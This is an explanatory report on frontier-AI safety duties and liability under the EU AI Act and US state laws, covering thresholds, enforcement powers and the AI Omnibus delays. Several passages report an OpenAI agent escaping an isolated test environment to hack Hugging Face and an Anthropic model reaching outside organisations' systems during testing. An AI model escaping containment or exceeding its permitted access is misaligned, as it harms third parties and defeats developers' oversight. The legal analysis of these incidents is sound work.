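# Safety rules and liability for frontier AI in the EU and the US, and their effect on commercial deployment

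## What are safety duties and liability, and which AI companies face them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The European Union and several US states now regulate the companies that develop these models. Some of the rules are safety duties, which apply whether or not anything goes wrong. For instance, a developer must assess a model for dangerous abilities, publish how it manages severe risks and report serious incidents. Liability arises from an injury and requires whoever is legally responsible to compensate the victim.

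Most of the safety duties are new. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026, while the US Congress has passed no equivalent. Liability law is far older than AI, and courts are only beginning to apply it to these models. Companies, officials and economists disagree about how much either kind of rule delays products or deters investment.

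### One hospital attack, two kinds of rule

Suppose an intruder uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and shut down its computers. This example is invented, but it combines elements of two reported events. After a similar disruption in October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances elsewhere and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients*. Attackers already use AI for break-ins. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against six organisations in late June 2026, including an Australian energy utility.

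The model's developer had safety duties before the attack began. If it skipped a risk assessment that it had publicly committed to, an official could seek a fine even if nobody ever attacked a hospital. But the US state duties are meant to prevent disasters, and an attack on one hospital may be too small to qualify. The California act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack in which an intruder steers the model through one hospital's network probably falls outside the definition on both counts, in which case the developer would have no incident to report.

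Liability has no such minimum. A single patient harmed because the ambulance had to drive on can sue under tort law, which lets victims of civil wrongs seek damages in court.

Its most common form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, a company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, so frontier developers already have considerable exposure to liability. The duty is widest for physical injury and property damage. The hospital's lost income would be harder to recover. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

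The patient must also prove causation: that the harm would not have happened without the developer's failure, and that the two are linked closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible. That close link is harder to prove when an intruder's crime comes between the failure and the harm. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer pays only if it left out a well-established precaution and the plaintiff can prove that the precaution would have prevented the injury. On that account, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The two readings are compatible, because many people can bring a claim even though few of them may be able to prove it.

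Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove a specific careless act. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* traces this rule to activities such as using dynamite and manufacturing consumer goods. For products, the victim must still show a defect, meaning a flaw in the design, manufacture or warnings that makes the product less safe than the law requires. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) sees an advantage in this focus on defects, because the court examines the product and has less need to reconstruct a developer's opaque internal practices. In the hospital case, the main question would be whether a model has a defective design if an intruder can use prompts to get around its safeguards.

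The hospital could sue over a breach of the safety duties themselves only if the statute contains a private right of action, which lets individuals sue instead of or alongside officials. Under California's act, only the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can seek civil penalties, though employees whom a developer punishes for reporting dangers can sue. Illinois's act also gives individuals no right to enforce it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The hospital can still sue for negligence, since California's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". However, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, on conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

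Officials can also sue under general law, and one such case has features of both safety duties and liability. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California's attorney general sued in November. The state alleges that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance", an old legal category for conduct that endangers the public, and asks a judge to order changes and take away the profits from those practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. The suit followed an incident, as a liability claim would, but much of what the state seeks concerns future conduct.

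### The chain from developer to user

The example so far has one defendant, but in practice a developer trains the model, a software company builds it into a product, and a business uses that product in its own work. EU law calls the developer a provider and the business a deployer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a longer chain: company A supplies the training data, B trains the model, C trains it further (fine-tuning), D puts it into service, and a user then does harm. Proving each party's share of responsibility is difficult, even though courts can often make any one of the responsible parties pay in full and leave it to recover the others' shares from them.

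Part of the trouble is that a business user may not see a risk that others built into its system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, usually for commercial reasons. They may not know that they created the risk. The risk may also arise only when several components interact, and show up once the system is in use. Conventional manufacturers can often trace a fault to a part and replace it, but according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), AI supply chains lack the modularity and spare capacity that make this possible. The hospital also has its own supply chain. After a suspected ransomware attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe in November 2026, investigators were examining whether the hackers had come in through an IT supplier (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer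 treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*).

Legislators can settle some of this for safety duties by naming the party that owes them. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's guidelines leave the developer with the duties for the model and give the duties for the system to the company that builds the model into it. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider of it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that many EU businesses only modify existing models and should not carry every obligation for a small change.

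The computation threshold exempts nearly all companies that fine-tune existing models, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet a company can use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes that whoever removes the safeguards should bear more liability and the original developer less, though a court would still have to establish what each party did.

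### How laws pick out frontier developers

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a test that a company can apply early. Most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for this measure on the grounds that compute is a proxy for capability and risk, that officials can use it to require an assessment before training starts, and that only a few companies can afford the largest runs, once or twice a year.

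The lowest compute threshold is 10^23 operations. Above it, a model that can generate language counts in the EU as a general-purpose AI model, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). The Commission set this figure in guidelines that are not binding but show how it will enforce the Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. The threshold is a poor guide to danger because so many models exceed it, at least 324 by May 2025 according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

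The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it adds safety duties for such models. Epoch AI, a research group, listed 33 public models over this threshold in mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Many developers do not disclose their training compute, so the group often had to estimate it from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell which models near the threshold exceed it.

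The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations of training compute. This matches a reporting threshold in a 2023 presidential order, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above the threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and over 200 by 2030. In July 2026, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described only a handful. A fixed threshold can therefore cover few models at first and later cover many that are no longer at the frontier.

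A threshold based on training computation can also miss models it is meant to cover. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of the threshold regimes he compared counts inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that reasons longer or tries many answers. Thresholds can also miss models made by distillation, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's act as first signed covered some distilled models, while California's does not mention them.

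DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, judged to be almost on the frontier, may fall below both the EU and US thresholds. It uses 49 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for each token, or fragment of text, and a developer's post, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, puts its training text at 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold and about a tenth of the US one. This estimate is rough and leaves out later training, so the true total could exceed the EU threshold, but it is unlikely to be ten times higher.

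*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better measure. But inference compute depends on how customers use a model, which its developer cannot fully know at release.

The states add a revenue test. A developer is "large", and owes the heaviest duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This exempts small firms from those duties, but it also exempts well-funded labs with few sales, and a fast-growing company becomes "large" only the year after its revenue passes the threshold. California's act still requires smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report on each new model and to report critical incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to large developers. The legislature acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose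 catastrophic risk in future, and ordered a yearly review of the definitions. Crowell & Moring read the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

### Binding law and proposals

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, binds companies directly in every member state. An EU directive requires member states to write its rules into their own law by a deadline. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) gives December 2026 as the deadline for the revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product.

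A US bill becomes a statute once a legislature passes it and, normally, a governor or the president signs it, but its duties may start later. Of the three state acts, only California's was in force in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and many of the Illinois duties do not start until 2028.

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It rests on powers the president already has, and a successor can revoke it, as happened to the 2023 order. In December 2025 the president ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. The order did not itself repeal any of those laws.

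Federal law can displace state laws through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt a whole field or only part of it. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill on product liability, would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. California's act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules on the same subject.

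| Kind of rule | EU: who makes it | EU: who enforces it | US: who makes it | US: who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties for frontier developers | Parliament and Council, by regulation | The AI Office, part of the Commission | State legislatures; Congress has only bills | Mainly state attorneys general |
| Liability | Parliament and Council by directive; national legislatures and courts | Injured people, in national courts | Mostly state courts and legislatures | Injured people, in court |
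| Guidelines and voluntary schemes | The Commission, with outside experts | No direct penalty; the AI Office consults them when it enforces the Act | The president and federal agencies | No direct penalty |

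## What must frontier developers do under the EU AI Act?

The AI Act requires a developer to document its model, have a copyright policy and, if the model poses systemic risk, test it and reduce the risks. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model in the EU, and it initially decides for itself whether it has met these requirements. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to check that decision, and the Commission can demand changes, take a model off the market or impose a fine.

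The duties took effect a year before these powers. They have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The AI Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not delay enforcement of these duties.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, puts four duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whether or not the model is near the frontier. One is to write technical documentation and keep it current, so that the provider can give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists some of the required contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and acceptable use rules. The documentation must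 also cover how the provider trained and tested the model, and the test results.

Providers must give a separate set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products. These must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own duties under the Act, though providers can still protect their trade secrets. A company that receives too little information can complain to the European Commission, which asks for reasons and, where possible, evidence (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The Commission does not accept anonymous complaints, so some companies will hesitate to accuse a supplier on which their product depends.

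The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect rights holders' notices that their works may not be mined for data. Finally, it must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Providers must use a template that the AI Office issued in July 2025, as Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. This summary is the only one of the four items that Article 53 requires providers to make public.

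Providers of free and open-source models can skip the technical documentation and the documents for other companies if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. They lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The provider of an open model therefore has few duties beyond the copyright policy and the training-data summary until the model reaches the threshold of 10^25 training operations, when all the obligations apply. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

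### Added duties for systemic-risk models

A provider must notify the European Commission of a systemic-risk model, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Article 55 adds four duties.

The first requirement is to evaluate the model. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the provider must use standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.

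The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The word "development" has since mattered in a dispute over models still in testing.

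The provider must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the Act, serious incidents include those that lead, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to a person's health. An AI-assisted attack on a single hospital could therefore be reportable in the EU, even though it would probably be too small to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

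The last duty in Article 55 is to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the developer's safeguards.

Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave a developer unsure how much testing and protection is enough. The Commission had outside experts write a more specific answer.

### What the Code of Practice adds

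The Code of Practice appeared in July 2025 and has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright give any provider a way to show that it complies with Article 53. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with duties under Article 55.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes several passages where the safety chapter goes further than the Act. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They may continue developing, selling or using the model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Article 55 contains no such explicit stopping rule. But the company makes this determination itself, so the rule's strictness depends on the company's judgement and the AI Office's willingness to question it.

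Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model. The report covers how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to build, oversee or test other models, and outlines how they intend to develop it further over the next six months. The chapter counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must test for it.

Signing the Code is voluntary. When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had announced that it would not sign.

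Signing the Code doesn't change a provider's duties, but it affects how the provider proves that it has met them. Providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it. This is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply. Articles 53 and 55 do not extend that presumption to the Code, so a signatory can still lose a dispute with the AI Office over whether it complies.

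A provider that does not sign the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" (*Article 55*, reproduced by activeMind.legal). A company that, like Meta, has not signed has the same obligations as Google but must design and defend its own way of meeting them. A company that, like xAI, has signed only part of the Code must do so for documentation and copyright. Signing may also reduce a fine, because the Commission has to take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount.

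### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The main powers are in Articles 91 (information), 92 (evaluation), 93 (corrective measures) and 101 (fines) of the European Commission's consolidated text.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | The documentation under Articles 53 and 55, and anything further it needs |
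| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access to the model, including source code |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

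The Act calls most of these steps "requests", but a provider risks a fine if it ignores one or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under Article 93, the Commission can demand mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article sets no such condition for the harsher step of withdrawing a model from the market, though the general test of necessity still applies. A provider can also avoid an order by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter.

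The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model. It took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify the tools, conditions and time limit in its decision. Evaluators can be given as much access as any employee has, which may include the model's weights (its learned parameters), the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

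Outside experts may carry out an evaluation. To judge their independence, the Commission must look at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider being evaluated can raise concerns about the choice of experts. The independence check guards against conflicts of interest, but it may also rule out some of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

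For product launches, the most important power in the regulation is the interim measure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue in court that the Commission could not create this power in a regulation on procedure.

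How much of this the Commission can use depends on its staff. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people in late July. Either number is small, about one official for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

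The unit has outside help from a panel of 60 independent scientists. The panel can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

Critics still doubt that the EU can verify what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

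### The first requests for information

The AI Office began by requesting information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026, three weeks after the office's powers took effect. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents AI providers in the EU, so he probably knew of the requests directly. Later dates in the press seem to reflect when the news came out. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on September 9 that Virkkunen had confirmed the requests in an interview.

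None of these accounts gives the total number of requests. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some. In October she described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, which suggests a somewhat wider group.

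The AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 had made that question urgent. An OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations' systems during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report of October 14. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) also dates the requests about the incidents to October, which would make them separate from the August round.

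By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission was also asking the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It asked as well about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed both subjects at a special meeting on October 9.

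The Commission can request information without finding anyone guilty or deciding whether the Act covers the conduct in question. It would have to decide whether the Act applies before imposing a fine for the incidents themselves.

### Does the Act reach a model still in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the Act has an exclusion for testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore treated the cases as a test of how far the rules extend.

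The argument against the Commission begins with Article 2(8). As reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it says the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate exclusion covers models that serve only scientific research. A company testing a future product could not easily claim this second exclusion, but the first may cover it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*, the pre-market exclusion extends to "product-oriented" work because legislators did not want to undermine research and development. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exclusion puts testing outside the AI Office's reach.

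The Commission's supporters can answer that Article 55 requires a provider to deal with risks from a model's development. The Code's safety chapter is more explicit and covers the time before a model goes on the market. Pistillo separates these duties from the question of purely internal models, because they apply before release to models that the Act covers anyway. On this reading, a company that sells a model in the EU is also responsible for how it assessed the model's risks during testing. The Commission may be leaning this way. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

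The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so whether it applies depends largely on which models were involved and when they went on sale. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests that customers may already have been using it. If so, the exclusion would be hard to invoke for that model, even though the incident occurred in a test.

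The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this looks like the Commission's weaker argument. Although an agent that breaks into another company's live systems is acting in the real world, its developer had planned an isolated test, and the phrase more naturally describes a trial deliberately run outside the laboratory.

Unlike California's act, the EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal use, where a company has finished testing a model and uses it only for its own work. Such use can begin long before release. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He nevertheless finds several ways the Act could apply to internal use. The most direct is the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union".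 The Act could also apply if a business using the system is in the EU, or if people in the EU use its output.

A weakness of these routes is that they apply to AI systems, meaning finished applications, while Article 2 covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them "on the market". A company that uses a model only in its California offices could also argue that it puts nothing into service in the Union.

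Recital 97 partly closes the gap between models and systems. It treats a model as on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points out that the exception does not cover systemic-risk models. This is probably the best textual argument that a frontier developer's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. However, recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles leave out.

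Pistillo concludes that internal use triggers the Act unless the company developed and uses the model solely for scientific research. But he accepts that research and testing before internal use probably fall outside it. Even under this broad reading, the Act might therefore not cover an agent that escaped from a test if the company had not yet released the model or begun using it in its own work. The Commission has a much better case if the model was already on the market.

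### The investigations that may follow

On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary two days later, the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, neither company faced formal proceedings.

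If the Commission opens a case and finds fault, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full file if they keep it confidential. The company can challenge any fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

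The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a maximum of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it. A binding answer on whether the Act covers testing could therefore take years, during which developers will release many new models.

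## Which EU rules cover products built on these models, and why were some postponed?

The AI Act regulates frontier models separately from the products that companies build on them. A product is "high-risk" if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as choosing between job applicants. Both the maker of a high-risk product and the businesses that use it have extra duties. Separate transparency rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to mark AI-generated content. These took effect on August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk hiring tools were due to start the same day, but the AI Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them to December 2, 2027.

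### How a model becomes part of a high-risk system

A recruitment agency might build a tool that uses a commercial frontier model to read CVs and rank the applicants, and sell the tool to employers. The tool is high-risk under the Act because of its purpose. The Act uses that label only for finished AI systems, so it does not apply to the model itself.

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can count as high-risk in two ways. It may have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in employment, education and law enforcement. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product-safety law already covers and that needs an outside check before sale, as some medical devices do.

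Whether a hiring tool is high-risk depends mainly on how much it influences who gets the job. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that scores applicants or produces a "top 5" list is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, while tools that only sort CVs into a searchable database or schedule interviews are not. A tool can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*), so the agency can't avoid the rules by having someone approve each ranking. It could instead sell a product that does less, such as one that only schedules interviews.

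Some employers will paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using an agency. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's advertising showed the chatbot shortlisting candidates. On this reading, a frontier developer that sells a general assistant could owe the high-risk duties itself. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

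### What the agency, the employer and the model's provider must do

The agency is the tool's provider because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Safeguards AI's *EU AI Act Compliance Guide* lists seven requirements for the tool: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, transparency towards the businesses that use it, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Before selling the tool, the agency must also formally check it against these requirements (a conformity assessment), sign a declaration and add the CE mark found on many European products, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. It must register the tool as well.

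The agency can do the conformity assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessor, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus. As with frontier models, the company is the first to judge its own compliance.

The employer is the deployer, so it must use the tool according to the agency's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the employer must put a competent person in charge of oversight, ensure data quality, monitor the tool and stop using it if a risk appears. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Job applicants are not yet workers, but deployers must also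 tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them (Taylor Wessing).

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for this assessment and is taking comments until January 15, 2027.

The model's provider must already give the agency documentation under the rules for general-purpose models. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two must also agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the agency needs to comply. The AI Omnibus expressly includes AI models in this duty and lets authorities fine companies that breach it. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A small agency will probably have to accept a frontier developer's standard terms.

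The supervisor depends on who builds the tool. If a frontier developer sold a CV-screening tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. A national authority supervises the agency's tool and the employers that use either tool.

### When a modification makes someone else the provider

If the agency fine-tuned the model on past hiring decisions, it would almost certainly use too little computation to become a provider of the model. It remains the provider of the tool whether or not it changes the model.

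A different test decides whether another company takes over the provider's duties for a system. The European Commission's draft gives three cases:

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

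The last case could surprise employers. If a chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring and an employer sets it up to rank applicants anyway, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet all seven requirements for software it did not build. The draft sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how companies in the supply chain share responsibility.

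The original provider loses its duties for the changed system but has to help the new provider. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, this includes sharing documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider doesn't owe this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot's developer therefore has a reason to rule out hiring in its terms, and an employer that ignores the restriction could take on all the provider's duties without a right to this help. If courts follow the draft guidelines, though, the developer could not safely rule out hiring in its terms while promoting the chatbot for that use elsewhere.

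### Chatbots and AI-generated content

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not a system is high-risk. If the agency added a chatbot that interviewed applicants, it would have to make sure they knew they were talking to an AI. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026.

Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. The AI Omnibus gave providers until December 2 to start marking output from systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026. That deadline has passed, so the marking duty now covers those older systems too.

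### How the AI Omnibus moved the dates

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on November 19, 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), legislators separated it from the package so it could take effect before the August deadline. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and entered into force on July 27.

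| Rule | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for new systems | August 2, 2026 | No change |
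| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | August 2, 2026 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |

The European Parliament and Council of the EU said they delayed the rules because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. They argued that keeping the August date could have significantly increased companies' costs.

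The history of the standards supports this explanation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that in May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The drafting process has also drawn criticism, which the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, raised with the Commission in late November, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

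The Commission also missed its own deadline. It had until February 2026 to explain which systems are high-risk, but it didn't release a draft until May 19, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). By then legislators had already agreed to postpone the rules. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

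### The arguments over the delay

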